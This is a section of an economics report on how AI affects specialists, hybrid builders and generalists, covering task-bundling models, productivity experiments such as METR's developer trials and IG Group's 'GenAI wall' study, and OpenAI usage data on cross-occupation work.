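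Strong bundles are much harder to identify in advance than after their workers have survived. In a July 2026 talk, Garicano acknowledged that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). He expects the surviving bundles to combine high cognitive skill with social skill.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give another reason why partial automation can raise pay. In their model, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a job's tasks depend on one another. If a job has four tasks and AI does two of them as well as the worker did, she can spend twice as long on each of the other two. If doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, and output is the product of the four qualities, output rises fourfold. Exposure scores, which average AI's ability over a job's tasks, would then overstate how many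 workers AI will displace.

But a strong bundle can protect one worker while harming another. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm pays an expert the same rate even for easy work. Giving the easy work to someone cheaper saves money, but that person must first work out what the expert has done. For example, suppose a senior engineer costs $100 an hour and a junior costs $40. Testing a feature takes either of them 10 hours, but the junior first needs 8 hours to understand the code.

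| | Senior does the testing | Junior does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI (10 hours of testing) | $1,000 | $720 |
| AI cuts testing to 2 hours | $200 | $400 |
| AI also cuts the junior's reading to 1 hour | $200 | $120 |

Before AI, the firm gives the testing to the junior. Once AI has cut the work to 2 hours, it is cheaper for the firm to have the senior do it, and the junior loses the task even though AI does only part of it. Gans finds that a bundle can preserve the top job in this way and eliminate the less expert role below it. But if AI also explains the code to the junior, handing over the work takes little time and the division of labour returns. So AI can make jobs broader or narrower, depending on whether it saves more time on the work or on the hand-off.

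Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, start from the same trade-off and find a reason to make jobs broader. Without hand-off costs, it would be cheapest to give each task to a separate specialist. Hand-off costs make it worth combining tasks, although the firm then pays for skills that the worker isn't using at the moment. If AI does a task and a person only has to check the result, and checking takes less skill than doing the task, the firm wastes less money on unused skills when it adds that task to someone's job.

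### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Pay also depends on how many other people can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Forty years ago both did routine work, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

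Accounting software took over the easy part of accounting work, such as filing and simple arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what was left, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the difficult part, tracking and price calculations, and left counting and stocking shelves. Far more people qualified for the remaining work, and their competition held wages down. The newcomers in the four-worker example would have the same effect on the customer specialist's pay.

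To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in task descriptions, assuming that rarer, more technical words indicate more specialised knowledge. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment fell. They separated this effect from the effect of losing tasks in general, which tends to lower both.

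The inventory clerks are an imperfect test, because online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse workers in the same years. But higher demand alone should have raised their wages, so the fall in wages suggests that easier entry played a part. Other occupations could have changed for reasons that the number of tasks and the vocabulary don't capture, such as weaker unions.

Autor and Thompson's account complicates the K, because accounting clerks fall on the upper arm by pay and on the lower arm by employment. In their account, the effect on software developers also depends on which part of their work was difficult. Autor and Thompson note that basic coding may be easy work for a senior engineer and specialised expertise for a junior one. If AI takes over basic coding, the senior engineer's remaining work becomes more expert and the junior's less so. Senior pay should rise, while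 junior jobs should become easier to enter and worse paid, if firms keep them at all.

### AI that assists and AI that works alone

Chat assistants and agents affect pay differently, even when they have the same knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the hard problems to more knowledgeable ones. AI that can only assist a human mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

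A simplified calculation shows why. In it, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve, AI solves 80% of problems, and answering someone else's question takes half as long as working on a problem. The table gives each worker's income, measured in solved problems, when she works without other people.

| Worker | Knowledge | Income without AI | With AI that only assists | With AI that can work alone |
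|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mid-level worker | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expert | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

AI that only assists is useless without a person, so if computing power is plentiful, competition drives its price towards zero. The novice asks it whenever she is stuck and solves 80% of her problems. The expert gains nothing, because AI can't solve the problems she can't solve herself.

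An agent can earn 0.80 working alone, so its owner won't rent it out for less. The novice now has to pay for help and keeps only 0.60. The expert can supervise ten agents, since each gets stuck on one problem in five and each question takes her half a unit of time. The team solves 9.5 problems, and she keeps 1.50 after paying 8 in rent. If the rent fell to 0.70, her income would rise by 1.00, to 2.50, and the novice's by only 0.025. Cheaper agents therefore benefit people who can supervise many of them more.

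The mid-level worker gains nothing in either case, because she knows only as much as the AI. If AI improved until it could solve 95% of problems, the expert would be in the same position, since her advantage lasts only while she can solve problems that AI can't.

A chatbot that answers questions assists a worker, while an agent that takes a request, writes the code, runs the tests and fixes the failures is much closer to working alone. As such agents spread, the gains should shift from novices towards the most knowledgeable workers, and studies of chat assistants should become a poorer guide to who benefits. Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI no longer needs a person the "autonomy threshold", and he thinks it is higher for jobs with many connected tasks and relationships. AI may therefore remain an assistant in those jobs for longer.

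Ide and Talamàs place all knowledge on a single scale, so their model can't distinguish a specialist from a generalist. It describes a division by seniority or ability, and it doesn't explain where future experts will come from if firms stop training novices.

### Would firms rather hire generalists?

In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts the idea of strong bundles but predicts that companies will hire more generalists. He argues that people in strong bundles will remain specialists but will be few. In other jobs, he argues, AI's abilities are uneven and change so quickly that a company can't know which tasks it will need people for next year, so it will choose people who can learn what AI does badly and fill the gaps. Smith compares them to Japanese salarymen, whom firms traditionally moved between departments such as personnel,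 accounting and product design. He expects many other people to start very small businesses with AI agents.

The four-worker example allows a partial test of this argument. Suppose a firm has to hire before it knows whether AI will take over coding or customer work, and each is equally likely. A generalist will produce 2 either way. Either specialist will produce 4 or 1, which averages 2.5. A firm that hires one of each kind of specialist will get 5 whatever happens, compared with 4 from two generalists. Uncertainty about AI is thus not enough to make generalists the better choice for a large firm. An individual specialist has more reason for caution, because they have only one career and might produce only 1.

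Smith's argument is stronger if it is hard to hand work from one person to another. If AI leaves behind parts of many different tasks, each too small to occupy a specialist, a firm can avoid many hand-offs by giving several of these parts to one person. Gans allows for this, as do Demirer and colleagues. But Gans's model also implies that such a job will pay only what its hardest task is worth, so firms could hire many generalists without paying them well.

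Smith's evidence is thin. American workers are staying in their jobs while companies hire and dismiss few people, which he would expect if knowing one's own company had become more valuable. A weak or uncertain economy could produce the same pattern. He also concedes that the salaryman system may have contributed to Japan's low office productivity. His main example is software, where he says companies judged engineers in 2025 by how well they wrote code and in 2026 by how well they checked it. An engineer who commented on the post objected that producing code was never the most important part of the job. If so, software work has changed less than Smith thinks, and companies still need the expertise engineers already have.

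It is also unclear who counts as a generalist. Someone who can spot subtle errors in an AI's answer usually knows the subject well, and Smith quotes a writer who would have generalists defer to "a true specialist when the stakes are high". A person with moderate skill at everything may miss the AI's errors, like the mid-level worker who gains nothing from AI.

### What the models imply for each group

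None of these theories covers all three groups or includes hybrid builders by name. The table applies each theory to this report's definitions of the groups, so the middle column in particular is an inference.

| Theory | Specialists | Hybrid builders | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freund and Mann | Gain if AI takes over their side tasks, lose if it takes over their main one | Gain if their solid skill is in a task that remains, and can enter jobs that were closed to them | Change little apart from movements in the price of the product |
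| Garicano and colleagues | Keep their jobs in strong bundles; lose work in weak ones once demand stops growing | Do well where combining tasks improves the result | Lose tasks that firms can separate cheaply |
| Gans | Keep the top job and may absorb easier tasks | Get broader jobs if AI cuts the work more than the hand-offs | Lose easier tasks to experts, or earn little for a broad job |
| Autor and Thompson | Earn more in fewer jobs if AI takes the easy tasks; the reverse if it takes the expert ones | Can enter more occupations, but so can others, which lowers pay | Face higher barriers if easy tasks go, and easier entry at lower pay if expert ones go |
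| Ide and Talamàs | Gain from agents while they know more than the agents do | Gain from agents if they can correct them | Gain from assistants if they know less than the AI, and little from agents |
| Smith, in Noahpinion | Stay secure, but are few | Run very small businesses with agents | Are in demand inside companies |

Only Smith expects generalists to do well as a group. The other theories disagree mostly about specialists, whose prospects depend on which of their tasks AI takes over, how costly it is to separate those tasks from the rest, and how many other people can do the remaining work. An occupation's exposure score doesn't measure any of these. To tell the theories apart, a study would need to follow pay as well as employment. If employment falls while pay rises, as happened with accounting clerks, AI has probably taken over the easy part of the work. If both fall, lower demand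 for the workers is the likelier explanation.

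## Experiments: does AI narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers?

Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that AI assistants help the least knowledgeable workers most, and that AI working alone helps the most knowledgeable. Researchers test the claim about assistants by giving an AI tool to some workers but not others and comparing their work. Trials of AI working alone are newer and much rarer.

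If weaker workers gain more than stronger ones in the same job, the gap between them narrows, which is called skill compression. Suppose a new support agent resolves two problems an hour and a veteran resolves three. If AI lifts the newcomer to 2.6 and does nothing for the veteran, the veteran's lead shrinks from 50% to about 15%. On a chart, their two lines would move closer together instead of spreading apart as they do in a K.

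### The early trials

Most of the evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers comes from trials that began before 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who gave businesses technical help by chat. Some received a GPT-based assistant that suggested replies. It raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved about 30% more, according to SIEPR, while highly skilled agents did not speed up and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

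The company introduced the assistant in stages, so this was a difference-in-differences study and not a randomised trial. If managers gave the tool first to teams that were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. The pattern across agents still fits the explanation that the software passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else, which left the best agents with little to learn from it. Agents also gained more on rare problems than on common ones, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, and even experienced agents have little practice with rare problems. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that the gains lasted through outages of the AI system, so the agents had probably learned from the suggestions and were not just copying them.

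Trials with programmers found the same pattern. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, took 55.8% less time than those without it, and the less experienced gained most. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell the tool. The task also suited AI unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

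Cui and colleagues then tested Copilot on developers' ordinary work in three field experiments. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks on average, and recent hires gained more. The effect ranged from about 10% to 30% across firms, according to SIEPR. The experiments measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise this count without more work getting done, for example if developers split one large change into several small ones.

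In the standard trial on writing, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave some people ChatGPT for professional writing tasks. It cut writing time for people of every ability but improved quality mainly among the weaker writers. In a separate short-story experiment, which SIEPR also describes, AI improved less-skilled writers' stories and made the stories more alike. That fits the idea that AI pulls people towards its own standard, which helps those who were below it.

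All these trials tested tools that complete a line of code or answer a question. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews much the same research and finds that every study in it used a first-generation tool of this kind. Ide and Talamàs's model implies that such tools should narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

### Alibaba's best agents did worse

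A newer paper, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also finds that AI narrows the gap, but with losses among the strongest workers. It reports an experiment with Alibaba, whose shopping site Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chat support. Alibaba randomly gave some of its human agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

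Agents chose when to use the assistant and might have saved it for easy customers, so a simple comparison of chats with and without it would be misleading. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated its effect from the random assignment of access. To take an invented example, if access shortened the average chat by 2% and agents used the assistant in 40% of chats, it would have shortened those chats by about 5%.

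On average the assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. When Ni and colleagues sorted agents into five groups by their earlier ratings, the lowest-rated group gained most. Agents in the top fifth received lower ratings than before, left more customers dissatisfied and had more customers come back. Taobao's agents handle several customers at once, and chat records show that the best agents spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly when they used the assistant, which may explain their worse results.

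Part of the narrowing at Alibaba came from strong agents getting worse, which few companies would count as a success. The top agents may recover once they adjust to the tool. They were also the best of a fairly junior group, so the result may not apply to veterans. Although the evidence is new, the assistant dates from 2023 and is an older kind of AI.

### Advice that hurt weaker business owners

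Weaker performers can lose from AI when they have to judge whether a suggestion fits their own case, whereas in a call centre a suggested reply is usually good enough to send. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. Less-skilled entrepreneurs with the assistant had lower revenues and profits than those without it. SIEPR reports that they were more likely to act on generic advice that was wrong for their situation, while better performers drew out suggestions that suited their business. For example, advice to cut prices may help many shops but hurt one whose customers have nowhere else to go.

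This trial measured profits, which reflect bad decisions as well as saved time. If it had measured only how quickly the entrepreneurs wrote a business plan, it might have found that the weakest gained the most.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. One study found that AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially people without management experience or advanced business education. Another found that competent entrepreneurs learned more from AI and applied more of what they learned. These findings are compatible, since AI can make it easier to start a business without making an inexperienced founder better at running one.

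A trial with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff suggests that the type of task matters as much as the person. According to Harvard Business School, consultants with GPT-4 did better than those without it on product-launch work that involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. They did worse on a brand-strategy case in which they had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes. The researchers called this uneven boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier". AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, but the problem remains when it gives a plausible wrong answer that the user lacks the knowledge or patience to catch.

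### Experts on their own ground

Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on the same open-source project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real bugs and features that needed work, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

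The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers surveyed by METR had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The trial compares each developer's work with and without AI, which gives a small sample more statistical power. It also fixes the list of tasks in advance, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into three. But it covers only 16 people, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Because it includes no novices, it can't show how AI changed the gap between weaker and stronger developers, only that top developers were no faster with the assistants of early 2025 on work they already knew well.

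METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
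| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and METR calls them weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people choosier. The missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI, so the true saving was probably larger than the table shows.

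The effect also varied between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis has no data on tasks that developers didn't submit.

Later estimates are much higher, but they come from weaker designs. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The typical answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question, and the typical estimate for speed alone was 3 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers'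 own estimates had been in 2025.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

By November 2026, METR was comparing people using one AI model with people using another. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant had AI, so the pilot can't show how much the person and the AI each added to the other's work.

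Together these results suggest that skilled developers went from losing time with AI in early 2025 to saving a good deal of time in 2026. This shift is in the direction Ide and Talamàs's model predicts as assistants become agents. The early finding that AI helps weaker workers most may therefore describe a passing stage. Testing this properly would mean giving novices and experts the same agents and comparing their gains, and METR's studies were not designed to make that comparison.

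### Work outside one's own job: the "GenAI wall"

The trials so far tested weaker and stronger workers on jobs they already did, whereas hybrid builders take on tasks from neighbouring jobs. OpenAI's usage records give an idea of how often people do this, but measuring how well they do it requires grading the results.

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues ran such a test at IG Group, a British online trading firm, for *The GenAI Wall Effect* (2025). They recruited 78 employees in three groups. Twelve were web analysts, whose job included writing investing articles for the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who understood that work in general terms but had no experience writing the articles. The other 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technologists, with no background in marketing or writing.

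All participants first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants in each group AI tools that IG had built for these tasks. IG executives graded the plans and articles from 1 to 5, using a scoring chart from the firm's head of research. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) and *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) report the average scores.

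| Group | People | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

In planning, AI closed the gap. The outsiders gained more than a full point and the analysts gained 0.3, and all three groups scored higher with AI than analysts did without it. In writing, marketers with AI came within a few hundredths of a point of the analysts. Technologists with AI stayed about half a point behind, scoring 3.42 compared with 3.38 for technologists without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call this a "GenAI wall", the point beyond which AI does little to narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders.

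AI made both tasks much faster. According to Rand, participants planned an article in 23 minutes with AI and 63 without it, and wrote one in 22 minutes instead of 87. If the technologists saved as much time as the average participant, AI let them produce an equally mediocre article in a quarter of the time. A trial that measured only speed would not have detected the wall.

### Why the technologists fell short

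All participants with AI had the same tools, so the difference lay in what they did with the drafts. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by Iavor Bojinov, one of the experiment's researchers, draws on interviews held afterwards. Marketers had never written a marketing article, but they knew what a good one looked like, so they could build on the draft. Technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened the text below the length that search engines favour, and removed the lines that invite a reader to open an account or find out more. One data scientist said he had added "random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

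Other technologists pasted in the AI's text unchanged, according to Harvard Business Review. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that people working in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If technologists spoiled good drafts, they would have done better to leave them alone, but if the drafts were mediocre to begin with, the technologists needed knowledge they didn't have. To tell which problem mattered more, the graders would need to score the AI's unedited drafts.

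Planning was easier for outsiders because a plan follows a template, and people can tell whether a list of headings makes sense even if they couldn't write the article. Rand says technologists were also used to working in this structured way. So the wall depends on the task as well as on how far the person is from it.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. If the researchers split each group evenly, only about six analysts wrote with AI. If individual scores typically vary by 0.6 points around the average, the margin of error on the difference between six analysts and 13 marketers would be almost 0.6 points either way, which is more than the gap between the analysts and the technologists. The marketers may have matched the analysts, but with so few analysts the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The 0.5-point gap between marketers and technologists is more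 certain because those groups were larger, giving a margin of about 0.4 on the same assumptions. The improvement in the outsiders' plans is the most reliable result, at more than twice its margin of error.

Other research on technical work partly agrees. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running, said in interviews that AI brought more advanced tasks within their reach. But one estimated that AI completes "60 to 70%" of a task, and said the adjustments needed to finish it still take expertise.

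By contrast, researchers who took part in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) found AI most helpful where they knew least. One participant, an expert in operations management, learned little from it in her own field but said it was educating her in labour economics. She was describing how useful AI felt to her, which nobody at IG measured. AI can teach a newcomer a lot about a field and still leave her work worse than that of people who have spent years in it.

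### Short distances and long ones

The marketers at IG worked much as a hybrid builder does. They had a solid skill in one job and used AI to make up for their lack of practice in a closely related one. Olga Pirog, who was IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that AI speeds up expertise only for people who are "already in the neighborhood". For a server programmer, that neighbourhood probably includes test scripts, database work and simple web pages, but not a pricing strategy or an advertising campaign.

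The IG experiment is less direct evidence about generalists, because many of its technologists were specialists working far outside their own field. Their scores still undermine the belief that AI lets a capable person do any job without knowing the field, which is often the argument for hiring generalists. Charter reports that Donna Morris, Walmart's head of human resources, has predicted that office jobs will become more general because AI can fill gaps in people's knowledge, but at IG it filled only small gaps.

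But the marketers' knowledge of article writing was rather shallow. They knew enough to recognise a good article, and with AI that was nearly enough to produce one. A generalist with the same level of understanding in several related fields might do well in all of them. Bojinov told Charter that knowledge of a domain such as marketing will be vital, but that he doubts people will still make a career of one narrow part of it, such as getting pages to rank highly in search engines. The person he describes knows one field deeply and can work flexibly within it, which by this report's definitions is closer to a hybrid builder than to a generalist. If he is right, the experiment is bad news for some specialists too, since marketers with AI seemed to match the analysts' particular skill.

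The trial also tested movement in only one direction, sending technologists into marketing but nobody into software. Charter asks whether the results would look the same if engineers, product managers and marketers each built a new product feature with AI. The wall might be lower there, because a marketer who asks an agent for a web form can see at once whether it works, whereas a technologist can't see whether an article will attract customers. But the marketer can't see a security hole in the form, and the system administrators' experience suggests that the last part of the work would still need someone who knows what to look for.

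### Does the wall still stand?

Vendraminelli and colleagues designed the experiment in 2024, when AI mostly drafted text for a person to finish. Agents now carry out whole projects, and a current model would write a better investing article than IG's tools did. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to shift as AI improves, and advise companies to keep checking where it is.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. As long as that is true, somebody still has to find and fix the errors in the AI's work, and IG's technologists failed at that step. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for someone outside the field to notice.

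If AI one day writes the article as well as the analysts do, with no editing, distance will stop mattering. The technologist will then match the analyst, but so will anyone else who can type a request, and a firm will have little reason to pay any of them well for it. Inventory clerks were in this position in Autor and Thompson's study, where easier work brought in more people and wages fell. Hybrid builders gain from AI when it is good enough to let them take on the next job but still needs their judgement there.

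### What the trials hold fixed

In a trial, the researchers decide who gets the tool, everyone keeps their job, and the number of customers or articles stays the same. Afterwards the employer can change all of this. If 100 support agents each resolve 15% more problems and customers have no more problems than before, 87 agents can do the work. The company may well let the novices go or stop hiring them, even though they gained most from the tool, so junior workers can perform better while the number of junior jobs falls. As the pay-gap equation implies, a trial also cannot show whose pay will rise.

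Employers don't always benefit from the time saved either. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a large field experiment in many firms with Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Workers with the assistant finished some core tasks sooner. They answered as many email conversations as colleagues without it and replied somewhat faster, but the effect on a firm's sales or staffing depends on how workers use the time they save.

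In software, some of the time AI saves on writing code is lost at later stages. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. Developers wrote code more productively, but the firms' software output and employment changed by less. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, commented more and sent more changes back. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* likewise reports that developers with AI write much more code without releasing as much new software. The typical trial measures the writing of code but not the review that follows. If the reviewers are mostly senior engineers, AI adds to their workload while making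 junior developers faster, and a trial of junior developers would miss the added workload.

Trials are also short compared with a career. IG's employees spent less than an hour on an article with AI, and most of METR's 2025 tasks took a couple of hours. The K depends on whether someone who starts work with AI at 22 is an expert at 32. The system administrators worried that colleagues who check AI's answers instead of solving problems get less of the hands-on practice they need to check well. Pirog warned that firms which hire only experts to edit AI's work "destroy the pipeline for cultivating future experts". The support agents who kept their gains when the AI was down are evidence that people can learn from it. But they had learned to answer customers slightly better over a few months, which is much less than learning over ten years to tell when the software is wrong.

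## Records of AI use: people doing other occupations' work

The records of companies that sell AI tools are the largest body of evidence on task crossover, in which people in one occupation do work that usually belongs to another. These companies can count the requests people choose to make in ordinary work, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose the tasks.

### How OpenAI sorts messages

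In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages that US users sent to ChatGPT. The users had stated their roles when signing up for ChatGPT Business, and each belonged to one of eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. A language model matched each message to one work activity in O*NET, the database that Freund and Mann used. Chin and Richmond then sorted the messages into three categories.

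| Category | Rule | Example for a marketer | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The activity resembles work done in most occupation groups | Scheduling a meeting | 61.5% |
| Own occupation | O*NET links the activity, or a very similar one, to the user's occupation | Planning a campaign | 21.8% |
| Crossover | Any other activity | Finding a fault in the website | 16.8% |

Crossover makes up about one work message in six. Excluding generic messages, it makes up 43.5% of the rest (16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8)), the figure OpenAI put in its headlines. By occupation, that share ranges from 28% to 77%, with customer-experience staff the highest. It is also above half for designers (75%), human-resources staff (69%), legal staff (56%) and marketers (53%).

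A high percentage doesn't mean that people spend most of their time on other people's jobs. Suppose a designer draws for 35 hours a week without ChatGPT and spends one hour on a spreadsheet, for which she sends it ten messages. Her record would be 100% crossover, although the spreadsheet took less than 3% of her week. People probably ask for help most where they know least, so the records are likely to overstate how far jobs have widened.

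The figures also don't show that AI caused people to take on other occupations' work. O*NET describes how occupations have divided work in the past, so a designer who has always written the text for her own pages would count as doing a marketer's work. According to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows*, the researchers can't tell new cross-occupation work from duties people already had. They also don't know whether people used ChatGPT's answers, how good the answers were, or whether a specialist checked them. A technologist who hit the "GenAI wall" and wrote a poor marketing article would look the same in these records as one who wrote a good article.

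Crossover is slightly more common in small workplaces. Among people who send a typical number of messages, it accounts for 18.9% of messages in firms with two to five ChatGPT seats and 16.3% in firms with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms turn to AI when they have no specialist to ask. The heaviest users show no such pattern, and the number of seats does not directly measure firm size.

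### Engineering tasks travel further than engineers do

Chin and Richmond also measured the two directions of crossover separately.

| Occupation | Share of its own messages about other fields' tasks | Average share of other groups' messages about its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |
| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |

The 7.4% suggests that customers for engineers' work now do it themselves. Whether this makes engineers less scarce depends on whether they would otherwise have done that work. If a salesperson writes a small script that an engineer used to write for her, demand for engineers falls. If the engineers were always too busy to write it, they lose nothing, and they may gain work when the script breaks. Outsiders are most likely to take the easy tasks, which could leave engineers, like Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, with higher pay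 but fewer jobs.

Some of these tasks did not contribute to the scarcity of engineers. Troubleshooting computer applications, which a help desk handles in many firms, is among the three most common engineering tasks in all seven other groups. But it accounts for only 6.1% of the engineering messages that other workers send.

The 18.5% figure suggests that engineers use AI mainly to go further in their own field, at least by comparison with designers and marketers. This doesn't fit well with the popular idea that engineers are turning into hybrid builders, though a builder may need only a few messages to draft a customer interview and hundreds to get the code right. The figure may also be too high. To compare the two directions, Chin and Richmond assigned each activity to the one occupation it most resembles, so a task that engineers share with finance staff can count as finance work. Their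 stricter count puts no occupation above 30%, while this one puts designers at 35.2%. The messages also come from ChatGPT, so they leave out the coding that many engineers now do with separate agents.

### Codex and the spread of agents

Codex, OpenAI's agent, can open files, run commands and change documents or code. A request to Codex is closer to a piece of work than a question to a chatbot is, although it may not produce anything useful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. In the four weeks to 11 June, 17.3% of OpenAI's active users in outside organisations used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff.

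The number of Codex users grew fastest among people classed as non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that their number had grown 137-fold among personal accounts and 189-fold in organisations since August 2025, both from a low base. Johnston and colleagues classed people by what they mostly asked Codex to do, not by their occupation. A marketer who uses it mainly to build web pages would therefore count as a developer, and a programmer who uses it mainly to write memos would not. The growth shows that people now use Codex for more than code, but it is weak evidence of how many marketers have started coding.

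Better evidence of people doing other occupations' work comes from OpenAI, where more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. But these staff work for an AI company, can use Codex without limit and have expert colleagues nearby. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. In outside organisations, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI-generated text with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average member of a legal team.

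People are also handing over larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, and by May 2026 25.6% did. A language model made these time estimates from a 0.1% sample, and OpenAI calls them directional. In organisations other than OpenAI, however, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week studied, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. In Ide and Talamàs's model, experts gain by supervising many agents, so few users outside OpenAI yet work in a way that would bring those gains.

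The gap in AI use between firms is widening too. According to OpenAI, the tenth of business customers that used AI most generated 2.6 times as much text per active user as a typical firm in January 2026, and 8.3 times as much by June. Nobody knows how much of the extra text was useful.

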